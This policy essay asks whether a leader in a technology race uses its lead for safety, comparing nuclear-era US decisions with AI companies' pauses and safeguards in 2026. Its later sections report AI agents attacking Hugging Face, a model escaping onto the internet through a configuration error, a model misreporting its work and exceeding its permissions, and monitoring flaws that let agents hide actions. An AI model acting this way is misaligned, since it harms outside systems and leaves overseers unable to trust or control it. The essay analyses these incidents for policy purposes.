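In June 1945 a committee that advised the Secretary of War concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which also made one of the first estimates of a national technological lead. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level if the United States kept working hard.

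The 1945 Franck Report argued that nothing could extend the American nuclear lead for long. The basic physics was common knowledge, and Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, so it almost certainly had uranium. American industry could build more and bigger bombs than any other country, but the report warned that a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack by an enemy who feared being outgunned.

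The scientists gave two arguments for restraint. If international control was possible, the United States should demonstrate the bomb to other countries' representatives in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If control was impossible, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could. Other countries would then join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb would work. In five or six years, better methods of making explosive material could give the United States a substantial stockpile.

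The second argument resembles one in the current debate over AI, that a leader that moves more slowly gives its followers less to copy. On this view, restraint lengthens the lead, whereas Aschenbrenner would use up some of it.

The government accepted neither argument. A panel of leading physicists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. Less than a week later the Army published a general account of how it had made the bombs. The Soviet Union was also receiving details from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

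The government did try to trade its monopoly for an agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to destroy its bombs before controls began.

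Under Baruch's plan the United States would have surrendered its lead last, so it risked very little while the talks continued. It tested two bombs in the Pacific that July and kept making more. The stockpile grew slowly, to only 13 bombs by mid-1947, but more because of trouble with the plutonium reactors and postwar staff losses than because of any policy of caution.

By October 1947, Szilard (1947), who had signed the Franck Report, thought the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked and that events would probably be beyond either country's control within six months. Some scientists blamed the American position. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a proposal from its Brookhaven members, who thought it was a mistake to present the American plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

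The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. That summer the Central Intelligence Agency had judged mid-1953 the most probable date. People outside the government had made better estimates. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, writes that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years after the war. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Most officials were astonished anyway, because they had forgotten the scientists' estimates or had never heard them.

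This episode counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a commanding lead would persuade a rival to accept a deal. The United States had a nuclear monopoly, the largest lead possible, and its offer still failed. Aschenbrenner could reply that the rival must know it cannot win, whereas Stalin had good reason to expect a Soviet bomb within a few years. That is fair, but a Chinese government a year or two behind in AI might be just as confident of catching up.

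### The hydrogen bomb

The loss of the monopoly led almost at once to a proposal to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful. On October 5, 1949, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort to develop it, which he called "the way to stay ahead".

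The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They nevertheless opposed an all-out programme, and all eight members present hoped the world could avoid the weapon altogether.

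Six of the eight advisers, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. If the Soviets did build one and use it, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

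The committee still wanted the United States to compete. It called for more material for atomic bombs, more weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make an atomic explosion more efficient. These measures would have strengthened the atomic arsenal, which made it tolerable to give up the hydrogen bomb.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and argued that American restraint would not prevent others from building it. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) split three to two against going ahead, and the commission told President Truman that it could not settle the question itself.

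In The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. At a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, Truman received a two-page recommendation to proceed. He asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case "we have no choice".

Secrecy had kept the number of participants very small, and some of them knew little about the American position. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never asked or learned how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not have judged how much of its lead it could safely lose. Nobody told Truman about the idea of a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which the two physicists' proposal came close to. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, since nobody could be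 sure of having a working hydrogen bomb without testing it. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw, but that this third one may have been a great missed opportunity.

In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public that work on atomic weapons of all kinds would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that officials had worried that even a feasibility study would make it harder to stop later. Their worry was justified. After the scientists made progress, Foster wrote *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* on behalf of the Defense Department, asking to reconsider the scale of the effort because the new developments were so significant.

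### What waiting would have cost

York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed the worst case, in which the Soviet Union ignored the American example and went ahead.

The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, but its design could not be scaled up without limit, and an ordinary American atomic bomb tested in 1952 was probably more powerful. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead was either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts.

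In York's alternative history, the United States begins a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The real programme took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the first explosion. At the same pace, the alternative programme would have produced its first explosion in the spring of 1956. York thinks better computers and continued research on boosted bombs might have made it faster.

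| Course of events | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | About 1 to 3 years ahead |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

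In the middle row, the Soviet bomb comes later because the Soviet Union would have had less to learn from. The American explosion of 1952 proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues about how that design worked. The leader's progress speeds up the follower's, as in the Franck Report's second argument and Gan's model of AI diffusion.

York thinks even the worst case would have been tolerable. A country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories and a far larger stock of atomic bombs. He concludes that the United States could have waited three and a half years, at the risk of being a few months late with one weapon.

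Truman could not have known this. The government had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by four years, so it had little reason to trust another reassuring estimate. The advisers had said only that a Soviet hydrogen bomb within a decade was by no means certain, but the Soviet Union had one six years later. In York's more favourable case, it would have taken eight or nine years.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but not its political conclusion. If a president had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to achieve a breakthrough, no assurance about stockpiles would have protected him from the political damage. A government may therefore be able to delay for less time than its engineers calculate. An American president who slowed AI development would run the same risk if a Chinese model topped public rankings.

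### The test moratorium and the test ban

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads. Fallout from atmospheric tests alarmed people around the world. At a National Security Council meeting that January, officials discussed how very important it was to develop small, "clean" weapons, which would require more tests. President Eisenhower spoke of the burden of armaments and the need to keep the hope of disarmament alive.

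Eisenhower's scientific advisers also gave him a competitive reason to stop nuclear testing. James Killian told him in April 1958 that ending tests would preserve an American technical advantage that would otherwise disappear within a few years. The weapons laboratories and the Defense Department were less willing to give up tests. Eisenhower offered to suspend them while the powers negotiated a treaty, and from November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing.

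The pause lasted almost three years and covered only tests. The American stockpile roughly tripled during that time. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a large new series of tests, which included the most powerful nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. President Kennedy hesitated to resume atmospheric tests, and the laboratories and test sites needed time to prepare. This eight-month delay is an example of the restart time that a leading country has to subtract from its usable margin.

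After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy wanted a test ban treaty to reduce fallout, improve relations with the Soviet Union and make it harder for other countries, especially China, to develop nuclear weapons. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on enough inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

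Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, defended the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty in the Senate partly by arguing that it would prolong American superiority. The treaty allowed only underground tests, which were harder and more expensive, and the United States had more experience with them. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its ability to detect cheating. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

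Both episodes reduced fallout and helped the countries learn to negotiate. The American lead also helped, because supporters of restraint could argue that the United States would lose little. But they treated the lead as something to preserve. Neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy proposed letting the Soviet Union narrow the gap in exchange for greater safety, which is what Aschenbrenner and Amodei would have the country leading in AI do with China.

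### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence, without waiting for an agreement. The United States then destroyed its stockpile. It had run a large programme for more than 25 years and had tested its weapons extensively at sea and on land. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme, so nobody could say with confidence how large the lead was.

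Several things made the decision easy. Commanders had never found much use for biological weapons, which acted slowly and depended on the weather. Nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and the United States could use them to retaliate against a biological attack. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, also argued that the United States was teaching poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Because the United States already had the most expensive weapons, it had the most to gain from preventing the spread of cheap substitutes.

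Another of Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons was that the United States, though a leading state, could not be sure of controlling them. He warned that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This reason has no counterpart in the decisions about the bomb.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, the worst known accident in a biological weapons programme. The United States fell far behind in biological weapons without losing a war or its position in the world, but its restraint did nothing to prevent the dangers that the Soviet programme created for everyone.

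### Locks and safety devices

The United States did better at making its own nuclear weapons safer than at slowing the arms race, but most of the safety improvements came after its lead had begun to shrink.

The plane that bombed Nagasaki took off with the plutonium core already inside the bomb. In January 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the cores from the Army. At the end of the 1940s, designers introduced bombs with a core that a crew member could insert in flight, so that a crash on take-off could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s the armed forces wanted weapons they could use at once, so designers sealed the core inside. Safety then depended on switches and on the design of the bomb.

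Scientists feared that some new weapon designs might produce a nuclear explosion if their ordinary explosives went off at a single point, for example in a fire. They normally checked for this by testing, which the test moratorium made harder. Eisenhower allowed Los Alamos to conduct a few dozen secret experiments with almost no nuclear yield, and these showed which designs needed changes. The episode supports the objection that a freeze on development can also block safety work, although a narrow exemption was enough to deal with the problem.

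In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion in one of them. Members of Congress had also just discovered how weakly the United States guarded its nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. In some places, a lone American sentry stood beside an armed foreign aircraft. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a number sent by higher authority.

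| Date | Change | American warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1949 | Cores pass to a civilian agency, and new bombs let crews insert them in flight | No Soviet warheads |
| 1962 | Coded locks ordered for weapons in Europe | About 8 |
| 1968 | New standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident | About 3 |
| 1977 | First weapon built with a modern system to block stray electrical signals | About 1 |

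Nuclear safety standards became stricter as the US lead shrank, but accidents, inspections and better engineering explain the timing better than the balance of forces does. Most of the safety devices added little cost and did not delay the next weapon, so the government could adopt them without first deciding that its lead was large enough. Some commanders disliked the locks on weapons because they might delay a launch in wartime, and many weapons based in the United States went without them for years.

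American officials also publicly described the locks in December 1962, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States had a reason to help its rival prevent an accidental launch, since one would have endangered Americans too. The same reasoning could apply to sharing methods for keeping an AI system under its developers' control, as long as the methods did not also make the system more capable.

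### How well the comparison holds

In the six cases, the United States never knowingly let its main rival gain on it in the most important weapon in order to make its own weapon safer. It held back when it could keep most of its advantage or had a more powerful weapon to rely on. This record is evidence against the idea that a lead is enough to make a government cautious, but it is moderately encouraging about limits that restrain both sides or require the leader to give up little.

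Six cases from one country cannot show how often leaders choose restraint. The cases also influenced each other. The Soviet bomb of 1949 shaped the decision of 1950, and the sudden end of the moratorium explains much of what the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963. Historians know far less about how Soviet leaders would have responded to other American choices, and the value of restraint often depended on that response.

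The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an AI developer that waited could end up with a system less likely to turn against it, whatever its rivals did. Building the atomic bomb two years later would not have made it any less dangerous to Americans. Delaying the bomb was useful mainly if other countries also held back, and officials like Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, saw no reason why they would.

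The early fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere proved groundless, but nuclear weapons sometimes surprised their makers. In 1954 the General Advisory Committee heard that a hydrogen bomb expected to yield between 2 and 8 megatons had yielded 14, and that its fallout raised very serious problems. But the explosion was over in moments, and scientists could study what had gone wrong before the next one. None of the officials who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought it might pursue aims of its own.

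A president who believed that about an AI system would have a reason for caution that Truman lacked. Nixon's decision is the closest parallel, and it suggests that fear of losing control can matter. But Nixon was giving up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted, whereas AI has enormous civilian and military value. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb even though his scientific advisers could foresee no peaceful use for it.

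Other differences make an AI lead harder to use as a safety margin. The United States could consider going without the hydrogen bomb because it had hundreds of atomic bombs. If superintelligence could disable a country's other weapons, as Aschenbrenner fears, a country without it would have no such fallback. The United States could also detect Soviet tests from a distance, while a rival could develop AI in ordinary-looking data centers. York could dismiss a delay of five months because bombs took years to produce in quantity. A company can run a finished AI model on every suitable chip it has within days, so a delay of a few months could matter much more.

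Nixon also had evidence that diseases can spread, because epidemics had killed millions of people within living memory. Most of the argument for slowing AI rests on systems that do not exist yet, so a president would have to give up part of the lead before anyone could demonstrate the worst of what those systems might do.

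## How AI companies and the US government have used their leads so far

AI companies have already faced smaller versions of this choice. They have delayed models, limited who could use them and stopped some training, mostly in 2026. A case is informative if the developer was ahead and more caution would have slowed it down. Few cases clearly meet both conditions, partly because outsiders often can't tell who was ahead.

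### Two delays in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In those seven months, it tested the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI could wait without losing its lead because no competitor had released a comparable model, and they needed about another year to match GPT-4.

OpenAI was less careful to avoid starting a race. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model than GPT-4 and set off a rush of competing products. By February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was using an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. OpenAI had also asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up competition. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that they predicted waiting another six months would reduce that effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

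Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and launched it on the same day as GPT-4.

Anthropic held back while it was ahead of the public frontier and stopped holding back when others caught up, much as we would expect if a lead gives a developer room to be cautious. Its restraint lasted nearly a year, but it could delay the race only until another company released a good chatbot, which OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022.

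In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to test its new models for safety. It had previously allowed several months. OpenAI had several close rivals by then, and competition probably explains some of the change, though automated tests had also made the work faster.

### Promises that depend on rivals

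In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise applies to a company that has fallen behind, and keeping it would give the leader more room by removing a rival. Arguably, it already applies. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if current trends continue for another year or two, they will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An OpenAI executive who believed him and trusted Anthropic to act responsibly would have grounds to offer help. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent 2026 launching competing models. OpenAI could answer that it expects to build AGI first, or that no rival's values are good enough. The conditions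 are so loose that a company could nearly always find a reason why they had not been met.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company needs before it develops or releases models with dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to remain more careful than the rival. This clause can apply only once a competitor has a system about as dangerous as OpenAI's, so a company with a long lead could not use it.

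Anthropic has explicitly tied its caution to having a lead. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

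There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone with a short lead achieves little. But with several American companies near the frontier, Anthropic may almost never have a significant lead, and it decides for itself what counts as one. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

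### Limits and pauses in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave its partners time to repair their software. No company has come closer to using a lead as a safety margin. The approach depended on Anthropic being ahead, because the partners' head start would end once a rival released an equally capable model without restrictions. Anthropic lost sales by restricting the release, but it didn't have to slow its research because it could keep using the model itself.

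OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company did not find out until about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In response, it stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

A second concern arose on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's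 own framework required it to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, and the company moved safety and alignment research into its more secure systems first. This is less like a simple halt and closer to the useful kind of pause in Gan's model, where research shifts toward safety. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

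Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 and released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests where people tried to trick the public version into helping with an attack, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI released it less than four weeks after first warning about its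 abilities. The company itself had set the danger threshold and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which revealed new flaws for it to fix.

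During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

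| Case in 2026 | Length | Main reason the company gave | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, from April | No fixed end | Ability to attack software | Research, and use by partners |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models due for release, August | 2 weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Smaller experiments and sales |
| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning, summer | Several weeks | Its own security incidents | Other training and sales |
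| OpenAI slows Astra, August 7 to September 3 | 27 days | Astra's ability to attack software | Work that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Permanent for that version | Dishonesty and exceeding permission | Work on later versions |

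### Why the companies held back

A lead does not explain OpenAI's pauses very well. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and its newest model had reached a danger threshold, but its lead had not suddenly grown in July or September. Its August announcement also does not mention being ahead of anyone.

The written threshold probably mattered too. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. OpenAI had therefore adopted the rule before it knew which product the rule would delay. It followed the rule only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when ignoring it would have been embarrassing. We don't know what it would have done if there had been no recent attack.

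The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents that caused it. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for tools to pace development, and OpenAI described its August pause as "pacing". When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a competing model on the day of the cancellation, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI therefore accepted a commercial cost when it had no obvious time to spare.

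Commercial interest could also explain that decision. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers might have rejected it. A company could therefore hold back such a model even if it were unwilling to give up much for safety.

Mythos Preview is the best example of why a lead matters, since Anthropic could control access only while it had a model that others lacked. Restricting access required a lead to work, but Anthropic did it because it feared what attackers could do with the model.

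These cases suggest that a company doesn't need a large lead to pause briefly. Circumstances in 2026 made pausing easier. OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents at about the same time, and Meta delayed an agent over safety concerns, so slowing down put each company at less of a disadvantage than if it had done so alone. All three companies were also American, and China was some months behind. Nobody has yet seen how they would behave if a Chinese company were ahead.

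### From two weeks to a year

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year. They seem to have been most useful for containment, which means keeping AI systems inside the environments meant for them. The company isolated risky experiments, monitored more of what its models did, and fixed security weaknesses that attackers or its own agents could have exploited.

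The improvements were incomplete. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter rules. On October 22 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

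It is less clear whether the pauses made the models themselves better aligned. In one OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits this large improvement to several long-running research efforts, so the extra weeks may have contributed little. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on honesty than its predecessor. OpenAI discovered the problem and canceled the release within a few weeks, but evidently could not solve it in that time.

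The new safeguards will also go on costing time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the models being monitored. If that were true of all of a company's research compute, it would need 1.2 chips for every chip it needed before. Under the rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, its speed would fall to

√(1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 0.91

of what it was, a loss of about one month a year. The true loss should be smaller because the monitors cover only some of the work. Even so, a permanent safeguard could easily slow a company more over several years than the two pauses of 2026 did. Parrack argues that a steadier pace would avoid some of these interruptions, but companies would have to put up with the cost of monitoring either way.

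A company would risk more by pausing training for a year than for two weeks. Its customers hardly notice a two-week pause, and its staff have urgent repairs to make during it. Over a year, competitors could release several generations of better models, and the company might lose many of its customers and researchers. Gan's model of competing labs supports the same conclusion.

OpenAI also knew roughly the conditions for ending each pause. Engineers could test whether a model could still reach the internet. A year of alignment research would be meant to establish whether a much more capable system will remain under control, and engineers have no comparable test for that.

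The longest delay by a company that was clearly ahead is still the seven months before GPT-4's release. This is weak evidence that companies can wait much longer than two weeks, because OpenAI delayed only the release and kept developing AI. Few people outside the company knew that it had anything to release, whereas investors and rivals would know if a frontier company stopped development today.

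These cases don't prove that companies would refuse to pause for a year. No company has yet had both a year's lead and strong evidence that its next system might escape control permanently, so the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind has not come up. The cases also come mostly from two companies over about six months, and outsiders rarely hear about it when a company considers a pause and decides against it.

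### The White House Accord

The federal government is better placed than any company to make a long pause work because it can hold back all American developers at once. So far it has asked them to check their own models more carefully. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

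The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. On December 3 they met officials and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

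- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The Accord does not limit the speed of AI development, so a company could meet every deadline while training larger models faster than before. Its provisions are much better suited to accidents like those of the summer, in which agents got into systems they should not have been able to reach, than to an intelligence explosion.

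The Accord could still make a slowdown easier later. Auditors who already knew how a company trained its models could more easily check whether it was respecting a limit, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators in place before coordinated pacing. The White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei would go further and require independent tests for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and let the government block models that fail. The White House showed it was willing to block models in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's, though only for a couple of weeks and over cybersecurity.

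### Chips for China

The US government has been more willing to give up part of the American lead for trade than for safety. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits.

Trump may eventually allow more chip sales to China. In November 2026 he suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he had also put off tougher limits on chips before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, because he did not want to "insult China just before you get there".

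Chip sales to China shorten the time it would need to catch up, as a pause would, but they don't give American researchers extra time to study their models. Supporters of the sales argue that they bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view that every month of the lead is too valuable to risk.

US export policy became stricter on November 16, when the Commerce Department announced its new rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain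 Nvidia chips.

A lead that depends on export rules is less secure than one that depends on better research, because the president can quickly shorten it by loosening the rules as part of a trade deal. A company or agency that planned a slowdown around a 12-month catch-up time would have to allow for that possibility.

### Talks with Beijing

In September Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical descriptions of the talks from the two governments, which both said they would exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue".

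On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would continue to compete.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but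 gives few details, and other accounts of the summit do not mention one.

Nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country down. In a speech at the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would use its lead to bargain for safety rules, but Trump does not appear to want such rules from China, however strong his bargaining position is.

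The talks may still be useful. If they led the two countries to test models in similar ways, each could more easily judge the other's safety claims, an ability they would need for a later agreement on pacing. The incident channel could also stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can only warn its rival about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
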